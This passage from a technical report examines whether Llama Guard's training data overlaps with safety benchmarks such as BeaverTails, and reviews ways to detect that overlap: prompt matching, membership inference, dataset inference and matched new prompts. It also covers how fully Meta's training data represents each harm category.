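Some tests don't use Anthropic's prompts. ToxicChat uses questions from visitors to an online chatbot demo, and SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts written by hand. These tests could still have reached Llama Guard another way, such as through the web text used to train the underlying Llama model.

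### Do published tests mention the problem?

Researchers have continued to test Llama Guard on the affected datasets, and the overlap is easy to miss. In 2024, Rao and colleagues tested the first two versions of Llama Guard on Aegis 1.0, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. They report in their appendices that these datasets use Anthropic prompts and that Llama Guard was trained on Anthropic prompts, but they don't connect the two facts when they describe the tests.

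The BeaverTails test set that Rao and colleagues used may be the split in which Meta found the overlap. They describe it as a sample of 3,021 items from the larger release's test set of about 33,400. But 3,021 is almost exactly a tenth of BeaverTails-30k, and the share of unsafe items, 57.4%, is closer to that of BeaverTails-30k (57.3%) than to that of the larger release (55.4%). These similarities don't prove that the splits are the same, but anyone with both files could check.

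In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) present a guard classifier from the games company Roblox and compare it with Llama Guard 3 8B on both Aegis datasets, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. They note that BeaverTails uses prompts from hh-rlhf, and they criticise reusing such collections because it limits the variety of prompts. They don't mention that Llama Guard 3 was trained on prompts from the same source.

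The overlap didn't help Llama Guard 3 much in this comparison, if at all. The model had the lowest F1 of the seven on all four datasets, for both prompts and responses. Policy mismatch probably had a larger effect. Two BeaverTails categories, "controversial topics, politics" and "non-violent unethical behavior", have no direct counterpart in Meta's policy. If a response encourages someone to lie to a friend, BeaverTails may count it as unsafe, while Meta's labellers would probably have marked it as safe.

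Ghosh and colleagues also report that a model they trained on Aegis 2.0 outperforms Llama Guard 3 8B. In any comparison on the Aegis 2.0 test set, Llama Guard 3 may have seen some of the prompts during training, while NVIDIA's model trained on items from the same collection, which NVIDIA's annotators labelled under the same policy as the test items.

### Estimating the overlap

Outsiders can't count the shared prompts, but they can estimate how many to expect. Suppose Meta drew its 10,500 training prompts at random from a pool of M prompts, and the makers of a test drew 1,000 prompts from the same pool. Each test prompt has a chance of 10,500 / M of being in the training data, so the expected number of shared prompts is

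1,000 × 10,500 / M

The size of the pool depends on which Anthropic dataset Meta used. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) lists 42,537 training records and 2,312 test records in the harmlessness data, and 38,961 records in the red-teaming data. The last column below shows the case where all 13,000 training examples reported in Meta's first model card contain Anthropic prompts.

| Possible pool | M | Shared prompts per 1,000, if Meta trained on 10,500 | Shared prompts per 1,000, if Meta trained on 13,000 |
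|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness data, training part | 42,537 | 247 | 306 |
| Harmlessness data, both parts | 44,849 | 234 | 290 |
| Red-teaming data | 38,961 | 270 | 334 |
| Both datasets | 83,810 | 125 | 155 |

If the two teams drew from the same dataset, about 700 to 800 of the 3,021 items in a BeaverTails test would have prompts that are in Llama Guard's training data, based on rates of 234 and 270 per 1,000. The real number is probably a little lower, because some BeaverTails prompts came from another source and some were edited.

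Random variation matters little here. For the pool of 44,849, the number of shared prompts would usually fall within about 26 of the expected 234. The assumptions matter much more:

- Meta may not have chosen at random. If it and the makers of the test both preferred the more provocative half of the red-teaming data, the effective pool would shrink to about 19,500 and the estimate would double to about 540 per 1,000.
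- The pool sizes count records, not different prompts. If many conversations start with the same message, the true pool is smaller and the overlap larger.
- Meta may have used some prompts more than once. If each had two responses, the 10,500 training pairs would contain only about 6,600 different prompts. For the pool of 44,849, the estimate would fall to about 146.
- The two teams may have used different Anthropic datasets. The overlap would then depend on how many opening messages the datasets have in common, which outsiders can count.

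The estimate also puts an upper limit on how much the overlap could raise a score. Suppose a quarter of the test items are familiar, and the model's accuracy on new items is 80%. If it got every familiar item right, its overall accuracy would be 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 80% = 85%. At most five points of that would come from the overlap, provided the familiar items were no harder to begin with. On BeaverTails the gain should be smaller, because the responses are new to the model and the labels follow another policy. Still, a few points can change the ranking of two similar models.

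### Matching a test against the public prompts

A researcher can replace part of this guesswork with a count, because Anthropic's prompts are public:

1. Download both Anthropic datasets and extract the first human message from each conversation.
2. Convert these messages and the test prompts to lower case and remove extra spaces, so that trivial differences don't hide a match.
3. Count the test prompts that also occur in Anthropic's data.
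4. Report the classifier's score separately for the prompts that match and those that don't.

The number of matches is an upper bound on how many test prompts Meta could have copied exactly from Anthropic's data. If 300 of 1,000 test prompts match, Meta probably used fewer than 300 of them, since it took only part of the data. If it drew 10,500 prompts at random from the pool of 44,849, it would have taken about 300 × 10,500 / 44,849 = 70 of the matching prompts.

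Removing all 300 matches would leave 700 prompts without this problem, but it would also discard about 230 that were probably fine. That loss is acceptable for a test that uses only some Anthropic prompts. For BeaverTails, removing the matches might eliminate most of the test. The remaining prompts would come mainly from its second source or be questions that its makers had edited, so they would no longer represent the original test.

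Step 3 misses prompts with small changes, including the questions to which Ji and colleagues added context. A researcher can look for these by measuring how similar the wording is, but translations are harder to find. Llama Guard 4's training data includes text that Meta translated from English, and Nemotron v3 includes translations of Aegis 2.0, so both datasets could contain Thai translations of the same English question.

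The bound also covers only contamination from Anthropic's prompts. It doesn't cover any prompts that Meta's red team wrote, the extra Llama 3 safety data, or the human and synthetic prompts added for Llama Guard 3. The bound is informative for the first version, because Anthropic's prompts may be its entire prompt source. For versions 3 and 4, a test set with no matches to Anthropic's prompts could still be contaminated. Tests that use only the model's behaviour could in principle detect such contamination, but they have problems too.

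Angulo and colleagues propose that anyone reporting a benchmark score also report what they know about contamination, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. For Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, a researcher could state that an earlier version had a confirmed overlap, that the overlap's current size is unknown, and how many test prompts match Anthropic's data. None of the 41 documents that Angulo and colleagues audited addressed all five of their types of contamination, although the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

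### Exact checks on open data

When the training rows are available, researchers can compare them directly with a test. They can also remove near-duplicates before training, as Rao and colleagues did for the synthetic harmful requests in WildGuardMix. They compared requests by their 3-grams (sequences of three units, such as words) and applied a threshold of 0.5.

The requests "How do I steal a car from a dealership" and "How do I steal a car from a garage" each contain seven three-word sequences (3-grams), six of which they share. Together they have eight distinct 3-grams, so their similarity is 6 / 8 = 0.75, and one of the requests would be removed. "What is the best way to take someone's vehicle?" shares no 3-grams with either, so it would stay. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4.

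Open data can also reveal problems that a dataset's users have overlooked. Nandwana and colleagues trained Roblox's classifier on 99,481 BeaverTails pairs and tested it on the BeaverTails test set. Ji and colleagues count only 99,734 different pairs in the whole dataset, including the test set. If the 99,481 training pairs are all different, at most 253 pairs were left out of training, so nearly the whole test set was in the training data. But the 99,481 may include repeats, because several people labelled each pair. Nandwana and colleagues also treat SafeRLHF as a test with unfamiliar prompts, although it shares its prompts with BeaverTails. An outsider can settle both points by checking the public data.

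#### The Baszta audit

Developers can miss contamination in their own data. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish safety classifier trained on 26,248 texts, many from public datasets. Before reporting results on outside benchmarks, they searched the training and validation data for each test item, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces.

| Benchmark | Test items | Found in the data | What the researchers did |
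|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | Excluded the benchmark |
| PL-Guard, adversarial version | 900 | 765 | Excluded the benchmark |
| KLEJ CBD | 1,000 | 149 | Tested on the other 851 |
| BAN-PL | 24,000 | 461 | Tested on the other 23,539 |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | Used all items |
| PolyGuardPrompts, Polish part | 1,725 | 0 | Used all items |
| Gadzi Język | 520 | 0 | Used all items |

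PL-Guard looked like an ideal test because people had labelled it carefully and it included safe text. Those qualities also made it attractive as training data, and its test files had gone into the training set as ordinary sources. Górski and colleagues write that they found the overlap only when they audited their sources.

On PL-Guard, the contaminated test, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text and flagged only 1% of safe text. On the Polish part of PolyGuardPrompts, which it had not seen, its F1 was 0.562 and it flagged 36% of safe text. The tests also differ in other ways, including PolyGuardPrompts' noisier labels and machine-translated text, so contamination doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the PL-Guard result suggests how high scores can be when a model has trained on complete test items with their labels.

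The known BeaverTails overlap is much milder, because it involves prompts without their test responses or labels. Meta also trained the first Llama Guard for about one pass through the data, while Górski and colleagues used ten passes for their leading configurations. More passes give a model more chances to memorise individual items.

Górski and colleagues caution that two datasets with no exact matches may still not be independent. KLEJ CBD, for example, comes from a larger collection that also supplied 38% of their validation data, so near-duplicates may remain among the 851 items they kept. They also note that they couldn't audit the training data of Llama Guard 3 and two other guard classifiers, so they could only presume that it didn't include the benchmarks.

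## Testing for contamination from the model's behaviour alone

Matching a test against Anthropic's public prompts only puts an upper limit on the overlap. Researchers can also look in a model's behaviour for signs that it was trained on a particular prompt. Open weights make this easier, because an outsider can compare Llama Guard's probabilities with those of Llama 2 7B, the public model Meta started from.

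### How membership inference works

Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. Membership inference uses this tendency to test whether a given example was in the training data:

1. Score each candidate example. The simplest score is the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the example.
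2. Score a set of similar examples known to be outside the training data (non-members).
3. Choose a threshold that only a few non-members pass, such as 5%. This share is the false positive rate.
4. Flag every candidate that passes the threshold.

Researchers test a method on a model whose training data they know and report the true positive rate, which is the share of real training examples the method flags. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues for measuring this at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Most earlier methods did badly by that standard, even though their average accuracy had looked respectable.

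A guard classifier can have low loss on an example because the example is easy, even if it wasn't in the training data. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on a blatant request for a bomb and 0.90 on an ambiguous question about medication. The bomb request has lower loss, so it looks more like a training example, but any competent classifier would label it correctly.

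Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the model with others that did not train on the example. A simple version uses one reference model and scores each example as log p(model) − log p(reference). If the reference gives the two correct labels probabilities of 0.98 and 0.40, the bomb request scores log(0.99 / 0.98) = 0.01 and the medication question scores log(0.90 / 0.40) = 0.81, which now makes the medication question much more suspicious.

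### Membership tests on guard classifiers

Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) describe *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* as the first systematic study of membership inference on safety classifiers. They trained the classifiers themselves, so they knew every training row. In one experiment, they trained two classifiers from the same chat model on separate sets of 2,000 BeaverTails items. Each classifier's training items served as non-members for the other, and each classifier was the other's reference model.

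The table gives their results for classifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC is the chance that a random training example scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only a small number of added weights. The pooled set has 5,000 training items and adds longer conversations to the BeaverTails items.

| Training | AUC from loss | AUC with reference model | Training examples found at 5% false positives |
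|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, LoRA | 0.517 | 0.653 | 16.4% |
| BeaverTails, all weights | 0.674 | 0.855 | 44.0% |
| Pooled set, LoRA | 0.509 | 0.597 | 13.1% |
| Pooled set, all weights | 0.545 | 0.722 | 28.4% |

Even the best of these results would leave many errors in a contamination check. Suppose 250 of 1,000 test prompts were in the training data, about the rate estimated above for BeaverTails. A test that detects 44.0% of training prompts would correctly flag 110 and wrongly flag about 38 of the other 750. One that detects 16.4% would correctly flag 41 and wrongly flag the same 38, so a flagged prompt would be almost as likely to be new as to come from the training data.

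Hughes and colleagues got better results by testing only examples that were difficult for a third, independent classifier. For examples labelled safe, this raised the AUC of the LoRA classifiers by 0.12 to 0.16. It helps because, as with the medication question, confidence on a hard item is more likely to come from memory. But a method that works only on the hardest items can't count the overlap in a whole test set.

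The paper mentions Llama Guard as a possible reference model for attacks on other classifiers but does not test Llama Guard's own training data. There appears to be no published membership test of the released Llama Guard weights.

### Why Llama Guard is a harder target

Hughes and colleagues trained for up to three passes through a small dataset, while Meta trained the first Llama Guard for about one pass through a larger one. Training data can be easier to detect after more passes through a smaller dataset. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), the AUC was 0.620 for a small language model trained once on a whole dataset and 0.744 for one trained twice on half of it. *Win-k* (2025) also found that detection improved with each pass of fine-tuning on small models, although one pass was enough to leave a trace. These experiments used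 ordinary language models, so the exact figures may not carry over to guard classifiers.

Llama Guard also produces very little output to measure. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) identified 66.3% of the Wikipedia articles used to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model, at a false positive rate of 1%. The method needs only the fine-tuned model and its public base model, both of which are available for Llama Guard. But each of an article's hundreds of tokens adds some evidence, whereas the verdict "safe" is a single token.

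The conversation in the input has more tokens than the verdict, and it might also carry evidence if Meta trained the model to predict the whole input. The Llama Guard paper does not make clear whether Meta did this or trained the model to predict only the verdict. An outsider could compare the probabilities that Llama Guard and Llama 2 7B give to each word of Anthropic's prompts. A pattern that singled out some prompts might suggest that they were in the training data. If there were no pattern, the prompts could still have been in the training data, because Meta may have trained only on the verdicts.

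#### The unknown input and label

Even with the right prompt, an outsider doesn't know the exact input Meta used, because Inan and colleagues dropped and renumbered categories to vary the training examples. If the order of the list changed with the numbers and at least one category remained, six categories could produce 1,956 different lists. For a prompt that violates one category, 325 of these lists omit that category, which changes the correct label to "safe".

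Running the model on all 1,956 lists is feasible, but the model probably saw only one or a few of them with that prompt. Averaging the scores would weaken any trace left by a particular list, while picking the most suspicious score would make false alarms more likely unless the outsider did the same for non-members. To test judgements of responses, the outsider would also need the unpublished response.

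#### No agreed non-members

Without examples known to be new to the model, a researcher can't measure a contamination test's false positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that this makes most such tests unsound as proof. In the laboratory, researchers can train models with and without an example, but for a released model with undisclosed data, they usually have to guess which examples it has not seen.

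Recent prompts can't have been in the training data, but they may differ from older ones in other ways. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, warn about this problem in tests that assemble members (examples used in training) and non-members after a model's release. If the old prompts come from Anthropic's crowdworkers and the new ones from GPT-4, a test may detect the difference in writing style rather than whether the model was trained on them. Most of Anthropic's harmlessness prompts must also be non-members, because Meta used only about 10,500 pairs, but outsiders don't know which ones. Meta could run the test properly, since it set aside a random quarter of the first version's data.

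Near-duplicates cause another kind of false alarm. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these tests often flag examples that merely resemble a training example. A model trained on "How do I steal a car?" might also be unusually confident about "How could I steal a car?" Guard datasets contain many prompts this similar. The test might therefore show that Meta trained on questions about car theft, but not which ones.

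A dataset's maker can avoid the problem of unknown non-members by creating 1,000 random strings, publishing one chosen at random, and keeping the others private. If a model trained on none of them, each string is equally likely to get the lowest loss, so the published one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. This gives the test an exact false positive rate, but the maker has to plant the string before anyone trains on the data.

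A model can also reproduce text that it is very unlikely to produce by chance. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, when shown a few items from a benchmark, continue with other real items and their answers. This is strong evidence of contamination, but the method suits Llama Guard poorly because Meta trained it to answer with a short verdict. Even if it did complete an Anthropic prompt, the text might have come from Llama 2's original training rather than from the guard data, so a researcher would have to check whether Llama 2 could complete the prompt too.

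### Testing a whole dataset at once

Evidence of training that is too weak to detect on one prompt may be detectable across a thousand. Dataset inference uses this idea by comparing a suspect set of texts with a similar set that the model was not trained on. It calculates several membership scores for each text, uses part of the data to learn how to combine them, and tests on the rest whether the suspect set looks more like training data on average.

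Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this method and two alternatives on 25 models. One alternative, post-hoc dataset inference, generates an artificial comparison set when no real one is available. The other, CoDeC, measures whether other examples from the same dataset help the model predict a text. These examples usually help with unfamiliar data, so CoDeC treats a lack of improvement as a sign of contamination.

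The researchers ran 335 checks where they knew the correct answer, and the methods were correct in 201 of them (60%). The following totals add up the study's results by method.

| Method | Correct | Checks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 | 144 | 73% |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 | 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 | 144 | 49% |

CoDeC's total counts uncertain results as failures. Dataset inference did best, with 28 of 32 answers correct, on language models for which the researchers had closely matched text from inside and outside the training data. On OLMo 2, a model with public training data, it wrongly identified two benchmarks as training data, apparently because their published training and test parts differed. It also missed the training part of one medical benchmark in all seven medical models.

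High accuracy can also be misleading. Post-hoc dataset inference was right in 13 of 15 checks on OLMo 2, but it flagged only one dataset. A method that never flagged anything would have been right in 12.

The weaknesses Zarzecki and colleagues found would affect a check of Llama Guard, although they did not test guard classifiers. There is no unseen set that clearly matches BeaverTails, and the suspect set would probably contain both prompts that were in the training data and prompts that were not. If only a quarter were in the training data, the average difference would be a quarter as large as if all of them were, and detecting it equally well would take about 16 times as many prompts. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace a clear record of where the training data came from.

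### Public prompts against new ones

Another approach is to compare a classifier's accuracy on published prompts with its accuracy on prompts written for the study. A large drop might mean that the published prompts were in the training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models this way on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy overall but fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests contamination as a possible cause.

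However, harmless prompts make up a much larger share of the public group than of the new one. According to the category counts, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless (38%), compared with 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). A lenient classifier gets nearly all the harmless prompts right, which raises its accuracy much more on the public group than on the new one.

Outsiders can remove most of this effect by comparing each model's accuracy on public and new harmful prompts. Young reports only the overall accuracy on harmful prompts, but outsiders can calculate the separate figures to within a narrow range, because only ten of the new prompts are harmless and a model must have passed between zero and ten of them.

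| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

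Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy is 26 points lower on the new group of prompts than on the public group, but it catches about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both. Nearly all of the drop comes from the new group's larger share of harmful prompts. A classifier that caught 22% of harmful prompts and passed 97% of harmless ones in both groups would score about 51% on the public group and 27% on the new one.

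Llama Guard's training data may still contain test prompts. The public group comes from JailbreakBench, two other jailbreak collections and a set of ordinary conversations, not from the datasets with known links to Anthropic's prompts, so it can't show whether the BeaverTails overlap raises Llama Guard's scores. Llama Guard also misses almost four fifths of the public harmful prompts, so it gained little from any that were in its training data.

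The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain after this correction, but this may be because the new prompts are harder. Difficulty varies widely even among Young's public sources, with the ten models' average error rate between 9% and 28% on the JailbreakBench categories and about 55% on the other two jailbreak collections. Young wrote the new prompts to test suspected weaknesses and acknowledges that this could have biased them towards attacks likely to succeed.

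Some labels may also reflect a stricter policy than the classifiers use. One of Young's borderline examples asks which household chemicals people should never mix. The reported error rates imply that Young counted a classifier as wrong when it passed such questions, although most people would probably see this one as a request for safety advice.

Because WildGuard's training data is public, a researcher could search it for the public prompts in Young's test, then compare the model's accuracy on prompts that appear there and prompts that don't. If the model did equally well on both, direct copying would be an unlikely explanation for the drop. Young reports no such search. Familiarity with the style of jailbreak prompts is another possible explanation, because WildGuard trained on thousands of them.

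Either leaked test items or practice on similar prompts can produce the same drop. Young writes that the gap can't prove contamination because it could also come from different prompts, overfitting to a style, or real differences in ability.

### A perfect score and a zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) compares a small classifier of the same name with other models, including one from the security company Protect AI. Protect AI's model had an F1 of 1.000 on a test assumed to have some overlap with public data, but an F1 of 0.000 on 200 items from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues interpret this as evidence of memorisation and a failure to recognise attacks published after the model's release.

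That conclusion has several problems. The first test had only 50 items, which a language model wrote for the GuardNet project. The project assumed that some would resemble known attacks, but it doesn't report finding any of them in Protect AI's training data. The dates are also uncertain, since both the classifier and JailbreakBench appeared in 2024.

The two tests also measure different skills. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the model as a detector of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text to take control of an AI application. The card warns that the model does not detect jailbreak attacks. A reader of the card would therefore expect a low score on JailbreakBench, whether or not the model had memorised anything.

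The F1 of zero probably comes from a fixed threshold that almost none of the items reached. Neves and colleagues describe it as the best F1 across all thresholds, but that is impossible if half the items are harmful, as they are in the full set of 200. Flagging everything would then give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The model ranked harmful items above harmless ones 60% of the time, which is poor but better than chance.

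GuardNet's own F1 fell from 0.923 to 0.714 between the same two tests, and its makers attribute much of this drop to the choice of threshold and the change of data. The same explanations could apply to Protect AI's model.

### Matching new prompts to old ones

A fairer comparison would use new prompts that differ from the old ones only in that they were unavailable when the model was trained. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) calls such a set a retro-holdout and builds one for part of TruthfulQA, a public test about common misconceptions. Its main requirement is that both sets test exactly the same task, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from a difference in the questions.

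For Llama Guard, a researcher could adapt the method as follows:

1. Take BeaverTails prompts that also occur in Anthropic's data.
2. Ask people to write a new prompt to match each one in topic, length, style and difficulty. "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?" might become "How do I open my flatmate's locked desk without the key?"
3. Mix the two sets and have the same people label everything under one policy, without knowing which prompts are new.
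4. Check that readers can't reliably pick out the new prompts.
5. Run Llama Guard on both sets and compare its accuracy, with margins of error.

Angulo and colleagues recommend a similar comparison between original and altered test items. They advise researchers to decide on the alterations before seeing any scores, so that they can't try many versions and report only the one with the largest gap.

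The researcher would also need a control, because readers could miss a difference in difficulty between the old and new prompts that affects classifiers. A good control would be Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on open safety data with Anthropic's prompts and close variants removed. It would share the first Llama Guard's pretraining but not its guard data. If Llama Guard scored 85% on old prompts and 78% on new ones, and the control 80% and 77%, their drops would be seven and three points, so about four points would need an explanation other than difficulty.

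To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 85% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 900 prompts in each set, if the prompts are treated as independent. Comparing matched pairs could reduce that number, but Young's 145 new prompts would still be too few for an effect of this size.

A remaining gap would show that Llama Guard does better on the old prompts than their difficulty explains. It would not identify which prompts Meta used, and some of the advantage could come from training on close variants. Even if there were no gap, some of the prompts could be in the training data without having raised the score.

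Writing and checking hundreds of matched prompts takes experts a lot of time. *Benchmark Inflation* suggests that test makers could avoid much of this work by keeping a random part of each new dataset private. They could then compare a model's scores on the public and private parts, and retire the test when a significant gap appeared.

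## Policy coverage: which harms and borderline cases the data represents

A guard classifier can have accurate labels and no test items in its training data, and still fail on a kind of harm that it rarely met in training. Policy coverage is how fully the training rows represent the categories and borderline cases of the policy. People also use "coverage" to mean a list of category names, or good results on a test. Suicide and self-harm shows how these can come apart:

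- A policy can name self-harm even if the training data has no examples of it.
- The data can have examples but no borderline cases. Perhaps every unsafe row asks outright for a method, and every safe row is about something unrelated, such as cooking.
- The data can include borderline cases, such as a nurse who asks which overdoses are most dangerous, and the model can still get them wrong because there are too few or their labels conflict.

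A model can also classify suicide-related content well with few labeled examples, because it learned a lot about suicide from ordinary text during pretraining.

Outsiders can read the policy to see whether it names a category, and if they have the weights, they can test how the model performs on that category. They need the training examples themselves, or a detailed description of them, to find out whether the data covers the category and includes borderline cases. Meta has published counts by category only for the first version of Llama Guard.

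### The first version's counts

The table combines the counts and test scores that Inan and colleagues report. The test column is a quarter of the prompts, the share they held out.

| Category | Prompts | Responses | Expected test prompts | AUPRC, prompts | AUPRC, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 4,292 | 979 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| Violence and hate | 1,750 | 1,909 | 438 | 0.857 | 0.835 |
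| Controlled substances | 566 | 581 | 142 | 0.944 | 0.922 |
| Sexual content | 283 | 347 | 71 | 0.692 | 0.787 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 222 | 42 | 0.798 | 0.716 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 89 | 96 | 22 | 0.842 | 0.943 |
| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 | 1,807 | | |

Criminal planning makes up 58% of the unsafe prompts, and self-harm 1.3%. After the split, Meta had only about 67 self-harm prompts to train on. The number of prompts in a category doesn't predict its AUPRC very well, though. Sexual content has three times as many prompts as self-harm but a lower AUPRC.

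The self-harm scores are also imprecise. The split was random, so the test set could easily have had anywhere from 14 to 30 self-harm prompts instead of 22. Suppose it had 22 and the model detected 20 of them, or 91%. (Meta doesn't report the real number.) The usual margin of error doesn't work for so few items, because it would put the upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

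(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 20 of 22 self-harm prompts detected, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 72% to 97%, so the model could miss anywhere from about 3% to 28% of such prompts. The same detection rate on the 979 criminal planning prompts would give an interval of about 89% to 93%.

The counts leave out a lot about what each category contains. Criminal planning covers crimes that fit no other category, so its 3,915 prompts could be mostly about theft, with hardly any about kidnapping. Each item also seems to have only one category, so a question about shooting someone would not be counted under guns if the labellers put it under violence.

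Meta also did not divide the 7,228 safe prompts by topic. To learn the boundary of the self-harm category, a classifier needs safe examples near it, such as a question about how to support a friend who has been cutting. The safe prompts could include hundreds of these examples or none.

The totals do show that the data includes one kind of difficult case, a safe prompt with an unsafe response, as with the question about buying a tiger. There are 7,447 unsafe responses but only 6,769 unsafe prompts, so at least 678 pairs are of this kind. The real number is probably higher, because some unsafe prompts received refusals.

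Inan and colleagues write of their data, "we don't claim that we have perfect coverage of our policy". They also say the taxonomy gives no specific guidance on sexual content involving minors, harassment or graphic violence.

### From six categories to fourteen

These counts can't replace the missing counts for Llama Guard 2, which has 11 categories, or Llama Guard 3 8B, which has 14, because the categories changed. The table matches the first version's categories to those of Llama Guard 2 based on their definitions.

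| First version | Closest categories in Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|
| Violence and hate | Violent crimes; hate; non-violent crimes, for threats |
| Sexual content | Sexual content; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation |
| Guns and illegal weapons | Non-violent crimes, for unlicensed firearms; indiscriminate weapons |
| Controlled substances | Non-violent crimes |
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm, which now mentions disordered eating |
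| Criminal planning | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes |
| No counterpart | Specialised advice; privacy; intellectual property |

The 166 prompts about guns and illegal weapons could now fall under different categories. A question about making an unlicensed pistol would count as a non-violent crime, while one about nerve gas would come under indiscriminate weapons. Without the rows, nobody outside Meta can tell how many prompts belong in each category. The self-harm category kept its name but now includes disordered eating, which the first policy didn't mention, so the old rows may contain few examples of it.

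Llama Guard 3 8B added categories for code interpreter abuse, defamation and elections. Meta had left defamation and elections out of Llama Guard 2, and in that model's card on Hugging Face it recommended handling them with other tools alongside the model, such as a system that looks up information. In the Llama Guard 3 card, Meta still warns that defamation, elections and intellectual property may require up-to-date knowledge, and it suggests a more complex system for uses where these harms matter a great deal.

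More training examples would not solve this problem, because even thousands of well-labelled ones would not enable a classifier to judge a claim about last week's news. A chatbot's statement that the polls close at 8 p.m. may be correct in one state and wrong in the next, and a new law could make it wrong everywhere. Under Meta's policy, defamation must be "verifiably false" and likely to harm a living person's reputation, so a correct label depends on whether the claim is true and whether the person is alive.

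### Which harms Llama Guard 2 missed

For Llama Guard 2, Meta published error rates by category on its internal test of responses. The missed-harm rate is the share of unsafe responses that the model labelled safe. An unsafe response counts as caught even if the model labelled it unsafe for the wrong reason.

| Category | Missed harm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 4.2% | 0.2% |
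| Privacy | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| Intellectual property | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| Hate | 19.0% | 0.5% |
| Specialised advice | 19.2% | 0.9% |
| Sexual content | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| Sex-related crimes | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27.7% | 0.2% |

The model missed roughly one in 24 responses about violent crime and more than one in four about self-harm. The overall F1 of 0.915 does not show this difference. Two categories, non-violent crimes and specialised advice, accounted for over 40% of its false alarms.

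Sexual content, weapons and self-harm had the fewest prompts in the first version, and the categories that replaced them have some of the highest missed-harm rates here, possibly because Meta never added enough examples. But privacy has the second-lowest rate, even though it wasn't a category in the first version. Meta may have added many privacy examples, or a leaked password may be easy to recognise.

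Meta doesn't give the number of test responses per category, but the rates imply a minimum. If they are simple shares rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, the 27.7% rate for self-harm requires at least 47 responses (13 missed), and the 26.7% rate for child sexual exploitation requires at least 15 (4 missed). At those minimum sizes, the 95% intervals would be 17% to 42% for self-harm and 11% to 52% for child sexual exploitation. The real samples may be much larger, but the order of the last four categories could easily be due to chance.

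The Llama Guard 3 8B card has no such table. Meta instead reports results by language and by tool. The model caught 93% of unsafe responses in English but 81% in the other languages.

### Why one sentence doesn't fix the line

Meta's one-sentence definition of specialised advice covers financial, medical and legal advice, as well as responses that indicate that dangerous activities or objects are safe. The table shows how three reasonable readings of the definition would treat three possible replies to a tenant who asks about a deposit that the landlord hasn't returned.

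| Reply | Any legal information counts | Only advice on the person's own case counts | Advice on the person's own case counts unless it recommends a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Landlords usually have a deadline for returning deposits." | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| "Your landlord missed the deadline, so you should sue." | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "Your landlord missed the deadline. See a lawyer about suing." | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

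Meta's labellers either shared a rule or each used their own. The missed-harm rate of 19.2% measures how often the model passed content they had labelled harmful, so a reader who doesn't know how they chose those labels can't tell what kind of advice got through.

The definition also combines professional advice with a different harm, claims that something dangerous is safe. A reply that says it is safe to run a petrol generator indoors is dangerous even if it contains no professional advice. The training data could include 5,000 examples of medical advice and no false claims of safety, and a count for the whole category would not show the gap.

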